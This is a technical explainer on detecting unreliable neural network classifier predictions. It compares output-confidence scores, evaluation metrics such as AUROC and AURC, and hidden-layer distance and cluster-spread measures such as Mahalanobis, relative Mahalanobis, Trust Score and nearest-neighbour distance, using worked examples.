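# Distance to class prototypes and cluster spread in hidden layers as signs of unreliable neural network predictions

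## Unreliable predictions and the two places to look for them

A neural network classifier learns from examples that people have labelled to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It returns an answer for every input, including those it handles badly, and often assigns a high probability to its wrong answers. Engineers therefore give each prediction a score for how trustworthy it is and pass the predictions with poor scores to a person.

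Most scores for flagging unreliable predictions come from the network's output. Others come from its hidden layers, which represent each input as a vector. The vectors for inputs of one class tend to cluster around a common centre. The network may misclassify an input that lies far from every centre or falls in a class whose examples are widely spread. Whether hidden-layer scores add useful information to the output probability depends on the kind of bad input and the measure of success.

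### One image through a classifier

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. Suppose a photograph of a gorilla enters it as a grid of pixel values. Each hidden layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights that training has set, and passes on a new list of numbers. The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer, and the vector it produces for this photograph, z, holds the photograph's features, often several hundred numbers or more. A final linear layer multiplies z by a matrix W with one row per class. The result is one class score, or logit, per class: s = Wz (many networks also add a constant for each class). The softmax function then turns the class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

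pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the gorilla's class scores are 4 for "ape" and 1 for "bear", the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the classifier answers "ape".

An output-based score uses only s or p, while a distance score uses the features, either z or those of an earlier layer. An engineer runs the training images through the network and averages the features of all the apes. That mean vector is the ape class's prototype, and the bear class has its own. The distance score for the gorilla depends on how far z lies from these prototypes. Cluster spread is how widely the features of the training apes scatter around the ape prototype. A distance that is common in a widely spread class can be very unusual in a tightly clustered one. The widely used Mahalanobis detector scales distance by how much the features vary along each direction, but its standard form uses one estimate of that variation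 for all classes, so it does not account for differences in spread between classes.

The linear layer discards much of the information in z. With 512 features and two classes, z can move in at least 510 independent directions without changing either class score. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) split z into a part that lies along the predicted class's weight vector, which determines that class's score, and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainders tended to point in a common direction for genuine members of a class, but not for inputs from outside the training distribution. No function of the class scores can capture all of this information.

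Inputs with the same penultimate features always get the same output. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores of both families fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have overlapping features.

### Three kinds of bad case

Jaeger and colleagues sort failures by their source, and the ape-and-bear classifier can suffer all of them:

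- An ambiguous input of a known class: an ape photographed from behind in deep shade, which could pass for a bear. Nothing about the photograph is foreign to the training data; it just holds too little evidence.
- A known class in changed conditions: an ape of a species that was missing from the training set. "Ape" is still the right answer. Blurred photographs and scans from another hospital's machine belong here too.
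- An input of no known class: a meerkat. Every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

The shaded ape's features probably lie between the two clusters. Its two class probabilities would then both be near one half, so an output-based score would flag it. A distance score may well miss it, particularly if the training set contained similarly murky photographs.

The softmax function has no "neither" class for the meerkat, so it divides all the probability between ape and bear. If the meerkat shares traits that distinguish one class from the other, that class can get nearly all of it. Li and colleagues describe a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently labels an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. A distance score may detect such inputs if their features lie away from both clusters.

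Low confidence also has more than one cause. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes an experiment in which the familiar data were clear and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits, and the unfamiliar data were pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, overlapped strongly between the ambiguous digits and the clothing. Li and colleagues got a similar result with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used output-based scores to try to separate ImageNet images that have more than one correct label from images of unknown classes. The AUROC (explained below) was about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

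Distance can also fail. The same researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training did not reward features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features fell among those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537 on the same scale.

It is also unclear how a good score should treat the unfamiliar species of ape. If the classifier answers "ape", a distance score that flags the image correctly detects novelty but rejects a right answer. Researchers therefore test scores on two tasks. In misclassification detection, a score must rank wrong predictions below right ones among inputs of the known classes. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it must rank inputs from outside the training distribution below normal ones, whatever the classifier answered. Jaeger and colleagues complain that most OOD researchers promise to catch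 a classifier's failures but test only whether a score can detect data from elsewhere. Their complaint is fair, and a good result on one task should not count as evidence on the other.

### Three scores from the output

The simplest output-based score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the pᵢ. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for both tasks. It needs no extra training or stored data, and it is still the usual baseline. For example, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the largest class probability, after calibration, to decide which cervical smears to refer.

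Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between class scores into large differences between probabilities. MSP can still be useful for ranking predictions, where only the order of the values matters. It separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, since real digits mostly scored even higher.

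Rounding can spoil the order. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, many probabilities round to exactly 1, so those predictions tie. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on a vision transformer (a type of image network) that classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In 32-bit arithmetic, about 82% of its predictions had probabilities that rounded to 1, and the AUROC for misclassification was 86%, compared with 95% in 64-bit arithmetic. A distance score that outperforms a 32-bit MSP may therefore do so only because of rounding.

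Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. With two classes, entropy and MSP rank predictions identically. With three, the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have an MSP of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

Energy skips the probabilities and works on the class scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

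E = −T · log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/T)

where T is a constant, the temperature, here equal to 1. Low energy goes with familiar inputs, so in practice people use −E, which is high for them. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores: scores of 14 and 11 give the same 0.95 and 0.05 as scores of 4 and 1. The value of −E is 14.05 in one case and 4.05 in the other. In general log MSP = E + max sᵢ, and for familiar inputs E tends to fall as the top class score rises, so part of the difference from unfamiliar inputs cancels out of MSP. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number (from the SVHN dataset) with MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99. Their values of −E are 11.19 and 7.11.

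According to *TriScore* (2026), energy is biased because some classes get systematically larger class scores even when the evidence for a particular input is no stronger. To correct for this, *TriScore* first subtracts each class's average score.

### Scoring the scores

Selective classification is classification with the option to abstain. The system accepts a prediction if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it. Coverage is the share of predictions that it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. A high threshold gives low coverage and, if correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones, low risk.

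Take ten predictions in order of their scores, most trustworthy at the top. Two of them are wrong, the fifth and the tenth.

| Rank | Prediction | Coverage if accepted down to here | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
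| 8 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 11.1% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 20.0% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The eight right and two wrong predictions form 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. All eight right predictions rank above the error in tenth place, and four rank above the error in fifth place, so the AUROC is 12/16 = 0.75.

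FPR@95 is normally a measure for OOD detection, so suppose that the fifth and tenth places hold meerkats and the other eight hold normal photographs. To calculate it, we set the threshold to accept at least 95% of normal inputs, then find the percentage of OOD inputs that are also accepted. With only eight normal photographs, we have to accept all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at rank 9. The meerkat in fifth place is then accepted and the one in tenth place is not, so the FPR@95 is 50%.

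The two measures can rank two scores differently because FPR@95 is calculated at one threshold and AUROC across all of them. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, using house numbers as the OOD inputs, FPR@95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%.

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column of the table against the one before it. At 80% coverage the system accepts eight predictions, one of them wrong, so the error rate is 12.5%, down from 20% with no abstention. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. Rejecting the half of the 10,000 test images with the lowest MSP cut the error rate from about 29% to about 6%.

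AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of the last column, which is 0.0946 here. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, so lower is better.

AURC depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the classifier. Even with a perfect score, which ranks every error below every correct prediction, the accepted predictions include errors once coverage exceeds the classifier's accuracy. For the Geifman and colleagues network, which has a 29% error rate, a perfect score has an AURC of 0.048. A random score would have the same AURC, on average, on a classifier with a 4.8% error rate, because random ranking leaves the expected error rate unchanged at every coverage.

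Their correction is excess AURC, the AURC minus that of a perfect score on the same classifier. With an overall error rate r and a large test set, the perfect score's AURC is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For the ten predictions, a perfect score ranks both errors last and has an AURC of exactly 0.0311 to four decimal places, which leaves an excess of 0.0635.

The correction is incomplete because, although every perfect score gets a value of zero, the value for random scores still depends on the error rate. It is about 0.24 with 29% errors and 0.05 with 4.8%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that excess AURC remains sensitive to accuracy.

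Jaeger and colleagues prefer a metric that also reflects the classifier's accuracy, because some methods change the classifier as well as the confidence score. They compared ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to predict confidence, with a baseline that averages the softmax output over 50 runs with random units switched off. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the better AUROC, but the baseline made the classifier more accurate and had the better (lower) AURC, 0.067 against 0.073.

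This dispute mostly goes away when the scores come from the same trained network, as distance scores usually do, because excess AURC then subtracts the same constant from each. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) also proves that, at equal accuracy, one score's ROC curve dominates another's if and only if its risk-coverage curve does.

When the curves cross, the areas can still lead to different conclusions. If the two errors in the table move from ranks 5 and 10 to ranks 6 and 9, the AUROC stays at 0.75 but the AURC falls to 0.0857, because an error near the top makes up a large share of the few predictions accepted so far. Traub and colleagues consider this weighting excessive and propose dividing the number of errors by the number of all predictions instead of accepted ones, which gives both lists the same value. Ranking 13 scores by their measure, AUGRC, instead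 of AURC changed the top three on five of six datasets. In the CIFAR-10 case they examined closely, most of the confident errors that raised the AURC were on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

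## Measuring distance to class prototypes

Every distance score compares an input's features, z, with information stored from the training images, usually the prototype μᵢ of each class i. The network already computes z to make its prediction, so the comparison is the only extra computation. The scores differ in what stored information they use and how they calculate distance.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

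Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance from z to a prototype:

‖z − μᵢ‖ = √( Σₖ (zₖ − μᵢₖ)² )

Here k runs over the features, and the image's score is its distance to the nearest prototype. With ten classes and 512 features, the engineer stores 5,120 numbers, and scoring an image takes about as many multiplications. The measure takes little computation, but it assumes that each class spreads equally in every direction. A gap of 2 in a feature counts the same whether that feature routinely varies by 2 or hardly varies at all.

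Cosine distance compares directions and ignores lengths:

1 − (z · μᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖μᵢ‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when z points the same way as the prototype and 1 when the two are at right angles. It takes about as much computation as Euclidean distance. It assumes that the length of z carries no useful information about familiarity and that the origin of the feature space is a meaningful point from which to measure angles. Adding the same constant vector to all feature vectors and prototypes leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but generally changes cosine distances. If the engineer rescales both z and the prototypes to length 1, a common step in preparing features, the squared Euclidean distance equals twice the cosine distance, so the two measures rank inputs identically.

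### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures each gap in units of the data's own variation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the hidden layers of classifiers, and most later distance scores start from their version. It works as follows:

1. Subtract from each training example's features the prototype of its own class.
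2. Pool what is left over from all classes and compute one covariance matrix, V. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. (Papers usually write this matrix as Σ.)
3. Invert V.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every prototype, d²(z, μᵢ) = (z − μᵢ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μᵢ), and keep the smallest.

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with prototype A at (0, 0) and prototype B at (6, 0). The shared covariance is diag(4, 0.25), so within each class the features are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations of 2 and 0.5). Because the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance from a point to a prototype is the sum of the squared gap in each feature divided by that feature's variance. For the point (0, 2) and prototype A, that is 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16.

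| Point | Euclidean distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 25 | 0.99 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.50 |

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from A in Euclidean distance. In Mahalanobis distance, (0, 2) is four times as far as (2, 0), because a gap of 2 is one standard deviation in the first feature and four in the second. In two dimensions, if class A's features follow a Gaussian distribution (the multi-dimensional bell curve), the share of A's examples beyond Mahalanobis distance d is exp(−d²/2). About 61% of A's examples lie farther out than (2, 0), 32% farther than (3, 0), and only one in 3,000 farther than (0, 2). Cosine distance is undefined here because A is at the origin and has no direction.

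The method assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud with its own centre but the same shape and orientation as the others. Sharing the covariance matrix V helps when each class has fewer training images than there are features. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, and 500 points vary in at most 499 directions around their mean. With 512 features, a covariance matrix estimated from one class alone would therefore have no inverse.

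Even the pooled matrix can lack an inverse if some combination of features never varies in the training set. Software then often substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which gives any such combination zero weight. As a result, a novelty detector misses inputs that differ from the training data only in that combination. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) avoid inverting the matrix in a related score by keeping only the variance of each feature, but this ignores correlations between features.

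The storage needed for V⁻¹ grows with the square of the number of features, reaching 262,144 numbers for 512 features. Scoring takes less computation than it appears from the formula. Multiplying all features by a square root of V⁻¹ makes the elliptical clouds round, and ordinary Euclidean distance on the transformed features then equals the Mahalanobis distance.

The Mahalanobis distance alone accounts for less than half of the improvement over maximum softmax probability (MSP) in a widely quoted result from Lee and colleagues. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD inputs. MSP had an AUROC of 89.9%, the plain Mahalanobis score reached 93.9%, and the Mahalanobis score with two additions reached 99.1%. The first addition changes every pixel of the input slightly in the direction that raises the confidence score, which tends to raise it more for familiar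 images. The second combines the distances from several layers. ODIN, an output-based score that uses the same kind of pixel change with softmax probabilities, got 96.7%, better than the plain distance. The researchers tuned the additions on 1,000 images from the same OOD collection they tested on, but the method still beat ODIN when they tuned both on artificially altered training images.

### Why confidence and distance disagree

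In the table, the point (0, 2) gets the highest probability although it is by far the farthest from both prototypes. The Gaussian model explains this exactly. Under the model, the density of class A at z is

p(z | A) = c · exp(−½ d²(z, A))

The factor c depends only on V and the number of features, so it is the same for both classes. Bayes' rule gives the odds of A against B as the ratio of these densities, multiplied by the ratio of the priors (how common each class is before anyone looks at the input). With equal priors, c and the priors both cancel. Taking the logarithm leaves

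log [ P(A | z) / P(B | z) ] = ½ [ d²(z, B) − d²(z, A) ]

For (2, 0) the log-odds are ½(4 − 1) = 1.5, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. For (0, 2) they are ½(25 − 16) = 4.5, which gives a probability of 0.99. For (3, 0) they are 0, which gives a probability of 0.50.

Only the difference between the two squared distances matters, so any distance common to both classes disappears. Multiplying out the square shows what that common part is:

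d²(z, A) = zᵀV⁻¹z − 2AᵀV⁻¹z + AᵀV⁻¹A

The first term, zᵀV⁻¹z, grows with the square of z. It does not involve the prototype, so it cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other, and the difference is linear in z. In the example, the log-odds are 4.5 − 1.5z₁, where z₁ is the first feature, and do not depend on the second feature. The model therefore assigns a point at (0, 200) to A with a probability of 0.99, even though its squared distance from A is 160,000.

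Output confidence therefore detects ambiguity, and absolute distance detects unfamiliarity. The point (3, 0) resembles the ape photographed in deep shade. It lies midway between the classes at an ordinary distance from both, so only the probability reveals the problem. The point (0, 2) resembles a meerkat that shares a trait with apes, and only the distance shows that it is unfamiliar. Energy does not help with (0, 2) in this model because the class scores are linear in z and do not depend on the second feature. A short distance does not guarantee a reliable prediction, since an attacker can alter an input to move its features close to a prototype.

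The features of a network trained with a softmax layer need not follow this Gaussian model. Lee and colleagues point out that the Gaussian probabilities have the same form as a softmax layer whose weight vector for class i is V⁻¹μᵢ, and infer that trained features might be Gaussian. But many other arrangements of features also lead to a softmax layer, so having one does not show that the features are Gaussian. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the class probabilities, not to fit the density of the features. In support of the model, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each test image to its nearest Mahalanobis prototype was about as accurate as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But this classification also depends only on differences between distances, so its accuracy cannot confirm that the absolute distances, which cancel out, behave as the model predicts.

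### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, thought the assumption of a shared covariance was implausible and investigated why the score worked anyway. A softmax classifier compares features with weight vectors mainly by angle, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a digit classifier with only two features and plotted the features, the ellipses of the shared covariance fitted the classes badly.

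Their analysis rewrites the distance along the principal components, the set of perpendicular directions in which the training features vary independently:

d² = Σₖ lₖ² / λₖ

Here lₖ is the gap between z and the prototype along direction k, and λₖ is the variance of the training features in that direction. Dividing by λₖ makes each direction contribute about 1 to the total on average across the training examples. A direction in which the features barely vary therefore counts as much as the one in which they vary most. If only a handful of 512 directions separate the classes, they make up a small part of the sum.

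They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network. A simple classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variance got 94.1% of test images right, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503 directions, it got 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. They then used various parts of the distance to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers:

| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis to class prototypes, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
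| Mahalanobis to class prototypes, directions 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis to class prototypes, directions 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis to one overall mean, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
| Euclidean | 89.33% |

The detector's performance came entirely from directions that are nearly useless for classification. Euclidean distance, which mostly reflects the high-variance directions, scored much lower. A single Gaussian fitted to all training images, without class labels or prototypes, matched the original score. For this kind of OOD input, the detector was measuring whether an image looked like the training data in general, and its distance to any particular class mattered little.

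In the full version with several layers, the class-free Gaussian also scored within about one percentage point of the class-based original on every pair of datasets when the researchers tuned both on the same OOD collection they tested on. When they tuned on one collection and tested on another, the two scores could differ widely. The class-based score was higher on one CIFAR-10 network (98.4% versus 93.0%), while the class-free score was higher on one CIFAR-100 network (76.7% versus 43.4%).

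A more important limit is that the finding came from tests on house numbers, which look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis with OOD inputs that resemble the training data. A network trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect CIFAR-10 images, which are similar small photographs from other classes. The pattern reversed, with OOD images standing out in the 120 directions with the most variance and looking normal in the rest. The class-free Gaussian's AUROC fell to 52.9%, barely above guessing, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score got 75.0%. Using only the 76 directions with the most variance raised the Mahalanobis result to 79.7%.

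The two results are consistent if strange-looking inputs disturb features that hardly vary among normal photographs, while ordinary photographs of unfamiliar classes differ mainly in the features that distinguish classes. Class prototypes matter for detecting these unfamiliar classes. An engineer who expects both kinds of input cannot rely on a single set of directions.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the features of each class are Gaussian, and every class failed. With thousands of examples per class, such a test also rejects small departures that may do no harm, so the failures do not show that the Mahalanobis score suffers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives more direct evidence. The quality of Mahalanobis detection varied greatly across 44 image models, and the paper links this to strong variation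 in the length of the feature vectors, which a Gaussian with shared covariance cannot accommodate. Rescaling the features to length 1 consistently improved the score.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

If the shared, low-variance directions drown out the useful ones for inputs that resemble the training data, one remedy is to subtract them. Ren and colleagues fit a second Gaussian to all training features, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance V₀. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the difference between the two squared distances:

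d²(z, μᵢ) − d₀²(z), where d₀²(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ V₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

The score is again the smallest value over the classes. In directions where all the prototypes coincide, V₀ and V are the same, so the two terms cancel. In directions where the prototypes differ, V₀ is larger because it includes the spread between classes, so the class-specific distance remains. Apart from constants, the result is a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the input fits the best class than it fits the training data as a whole. The method still relies on the Gaussian assumption, needs no extra settings, and requires computing one more mean and matrix.

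The researchers built a simulation to isolate the problem. Two classes had 1,024 features, of which only the first differed between them, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD inputs had a first feature around −3 or 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, and matched the classes in all other features. The first feature therefore adds about 8² = 64 to an OOD input's squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, but this sum varies between inputs with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,023), or about 45. An increase of 64 is hard to distinguish from this noise, and the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 83%. The relative distance removed the noise and reached 100%.

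Subtraction has a price, which the two-prototype example makes plain. With equal numbers of A's and B's, the overall mean is (3, 0) and the overall covariance is diag(13, 0.25), since the gap between the prototypes adds 9 to the first variance. The relative distances of the three points are:

- (2, 0): 1 − 0.08 = 0.92
- (0, 2): 16 − 16.69 = −0.69
- (3, 0): 2.25 − 0 = 2.25

The point (0, 2) now looks the most familiar of the three, although only one genuine A in 3,000 would have a larger distance to A's prototype. Relative distance discards the common term, much as the class probability does, and ranks these points in the same order. However, a point at (−6, 0), three standard deviations beyond A on the side away from B, has a probability above 0.99999 of being an A, but its relative distance is 9 − 6.23 = 2.77, the worst so far. Relative distance can therefore detect an input that overshoots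 a class in a direction that separates classes. It should do poorly on inputs like the house numbers, which are unusual in the directions it removes.

For networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch, the gains over plain Mahalanobis distance were mostly large on real data that resembled the training set. AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, from 88.5% to 89.7% with the two datasets swapped, and from 53.1% to 69.0% for DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. The gains over MSP were only 0.4 to 2.5 points, roughly what the example would lead us to expect from a score that has so much in common with output confidence.

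The advantage of relative distance mostly disappeared in large networks that were pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on the task. Plain Mahalanobis distance did better in three of six comparisons. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, for example, its AUROC was 94.4%, compared with 93.1% for relative distance. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had already removed many of the uninformative features. The bacteria task was an exception, with 55.9% for plain distance and 72.0% for relative distance. On that task, plain distance also got worse as the network improved. In the network trained from scratch, its AUROC peaked at 66.2% after 50,000 steps and fell to 53.1% by step 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

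### Trust Score

The distances so far ignore which class the network actually chose. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use it to look for misclassifications. Their Trust Score compares the predicted class with its nearest rival:

Trust Score = (distance from z to the nearest other class) / (distance from z to the predicted class)

A Trust Score below 1 means that another class lies closer to the input than the predicted class does, so the prediction may be wrong. The distance to a class is measured to its nearest training example. Before computing distances, the researchers can discard the fraction α of each class's examples that lie in the sparsest regions, as measured by the distance to their tenth-nearest neighbour. This keeps an outlier or a mislabelled image from raising the score of a wrong prediction. The researchers note that the distance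 to a class's centre can replace the distance to its nearest example, which turns the Trust Score into a prototype measure.

In the two-prototype example, with Euclidean distances to the prototypes, the Trust Score is 4/2 = 2 for (2, 0) and 3/3 = 1 for (3, 0). Like the probability, the score flags (3, 0) as ambiguous. The score for (0, 2) is 6.32/2 = 3.16, the highest of the three. With Mahalanobis distances (the square roots of the squared distances in the first table), the score for (0, 2) falls to 5/4 = 1.25, below that of (2, 0), while the other two scores stay the same. The choice of distance can therefore change which point ranks as most trustworthy.

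A ratio also discards absolute distance. The point (−6, 0) scores 12/6 = 2, the same as (2, 0), although it is three times as far from A. Distance alone brings the ratio close to 1 only when an input is very far from every class, as at (0, 20), where the ratio is 1.04. The Trust Score will therefore detect unfamiliar inputs only at large distances, if at all.

The Trust Score assumes that examples close together in feature space mostly share a label, but not that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, the network probably disagrees with the best possible classifier when the score is low and probably agrees with it when the score is high. This is weaker than predicting mistakes, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong where classes overlap, so a high Trust Score there does not mean that the prediction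 is likely to be correct.

In tests on five small datasets with few input variables, the Trust Score identified both right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did, for neural networks and for two simpler kinds of classifier. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. It gave little or no improvement on image networks, and the researchers call CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". Changing the hidden layer made little difference. The Trust Score also needs more memory and computation than a single prototype per class, because the training features must be stored and searched for every new input. For the image datasets, the researchers skipped the filtering step and compressed the features to 20 dimensions to save time.

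### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

Sun and colleagues use neither prototypes nor labels. They rescale the features of every training image to length 1 and store them. For a new image, they rescale z in the same way and use its Euclidean distance to the k-th nearest stored vector as the score. Because all the vectors have length 1, Euclidean distance ranks the training images exactly as cosine distance would. The researchers report that without rescaling, nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the features of an ordinary classifier.

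Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents one stray training image from making an odd input look familiar. The best k varies between datasets. The researchers tested ten values between 1 and 5,000 on a validation set and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so these values are 1% and 40% of a class, and the score for CIFAR-100 is no longer very local.

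The method assumes no particular shape for the class clusters, only that familiar inputs have plenty of training examples nearby. It also avoids the matrix inversion, which can be numerically unstable. However, it needs much more memory. For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, it stores 25.6 million numbers, nearly a hundred times as many as ten prototypes and one covariance matrix. Searching the stored vectors can still be fast, because approximate search software can go through billions of vectors in milliseconds.

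On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues got an average FPR@95 across five OOD collections of 29.2% with nearest-neighbour distance and 37.9% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five collections, by a wide margin on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its results were less consistent. Its average was worse because it did badly on two collections of scenes, LSUN (67.7% against 18.5%) and Places365 (83.5% against 47.8%).

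Part of their lead may also come from the rescaling, since Müller and Hein later found that it also improves Mahalanobis distance. Distance to neighbours worked better on networks trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes the rest apart. With this training, its average FPR@95 was 11.1%, compared with 16.5% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same network, and it did better on four of the five collections. Distance to neighbours also works on residuals, the part of the features that a model of the known classes does not explain.

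### Classes with several sub-clusters

A single prototype can misrepresent a class that consists of distinct groups. Suppose the training apes are half gorillas and half gibbons, with the gorillas' features centred on (−5, 0) and the gibbons' on (5, 0). Within each group, the variance is 1 in each direction. The ape prototype is then (0, 0), where there are no apes. If the engineer computes the covariance from this class alone, the gap between the groups raises the variance in the first direction to 26. A typical gibbon at (5, 0) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25/26 = 0.96 from the prototype. An input at (0, 0) has a distance of 0, so it counts as the most typical ape possible, although it is five standard deviations from the centre of either group.

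Sharing the covariance across classes makes the score worse. If nine other classes of equal size each have a variance of 1, the pooled variance is (26 + 9)/10 = 3.5, and the typical gibbon's squared distance rises to 7.1. Ordinary gibbons now get a suspiciously high score, while the input at (0, 0) still passes as normal. Checking for nearby training examples gives the right result in both cases, because the typical gibbon has many and the input in the gap has few or none.

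An alternative is to give each group its own prototype. Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, ignore the class labels and fit a chosen number of Gaussian clusters to the training features. Each cluster has its own mean and covariance, and the score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any of them. To avoid relying on a single number of clusters, they also try averaging the scores from several numbers. Each additional cluster needs enough examples to estimate its covariance matrix.

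Extra prototypes did not improve detection in a test on real images. Dua and colleagues took a network that predicts a patient's sex from a hand X-ray and tried to detect images whose brightness they had changed. Averaged over brightness levels, the AUROC was 81.7% with eight clusters, 82.0% with scores averaged over several numbers of clusters, and 82.1% with the ordinary class prototypes. This was not a demanding test of the idea, because a change in brightness may shift an image away from all clusters alike, and using more clusters would then add little. Sun and colleagues did not check whether the images fell into gaps between sub-clusters in the datasets where neighbour distances worked better. The argument for using neighbour distances when classes split into sub-clusters therefore rests mainly on geometry. An engineer can check whether it applies by clustering the features of each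 class separately and looking for a prototype with few training examples around it.

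## Measuring how tightly each class clusters

The usual Mahalanobis score pools the variation of all classes, so accounting for differences in spread requires measuring each class separately. Engineers can also use measures of spread to rank classes by how often the network is likely to misclassify them, or to judge a whole network or dataset. A measure that suits one use can fail at another, and in two of the studies below, more spread is the better sign.

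### Five measures of spread

The within-class covariance is the fullest description. For a class i with nᵢ training examples and prototype μᵢ, it is

Vᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σ (z − μᵢ)(z − μᵢ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the features z of the class's examples. The shared matrix V in the Mahalanobis score is the average of these matrices, weighted by class size. Vᵢ records both how much a class varies and in which directions.

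The root-mean-square radius keeps only the amount:

rᵢ = √( (1/nᵢ) Σ ‖z − μᵢ‖² )

The squared radius equals the sum of the diagonal entries of Vᵢ. If each of a class's D features has a standard deviation of σ, the radius is σ√D. The radius is much easier to estimate than the full covariance matrix. *PROTOSEAM* (Lampel, Klein and Sager, 2026) cites a general result that estimating a covariance matrix to within 10% takes on the order of 100 examples per feature. By that standard, the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class are enough for about five features.

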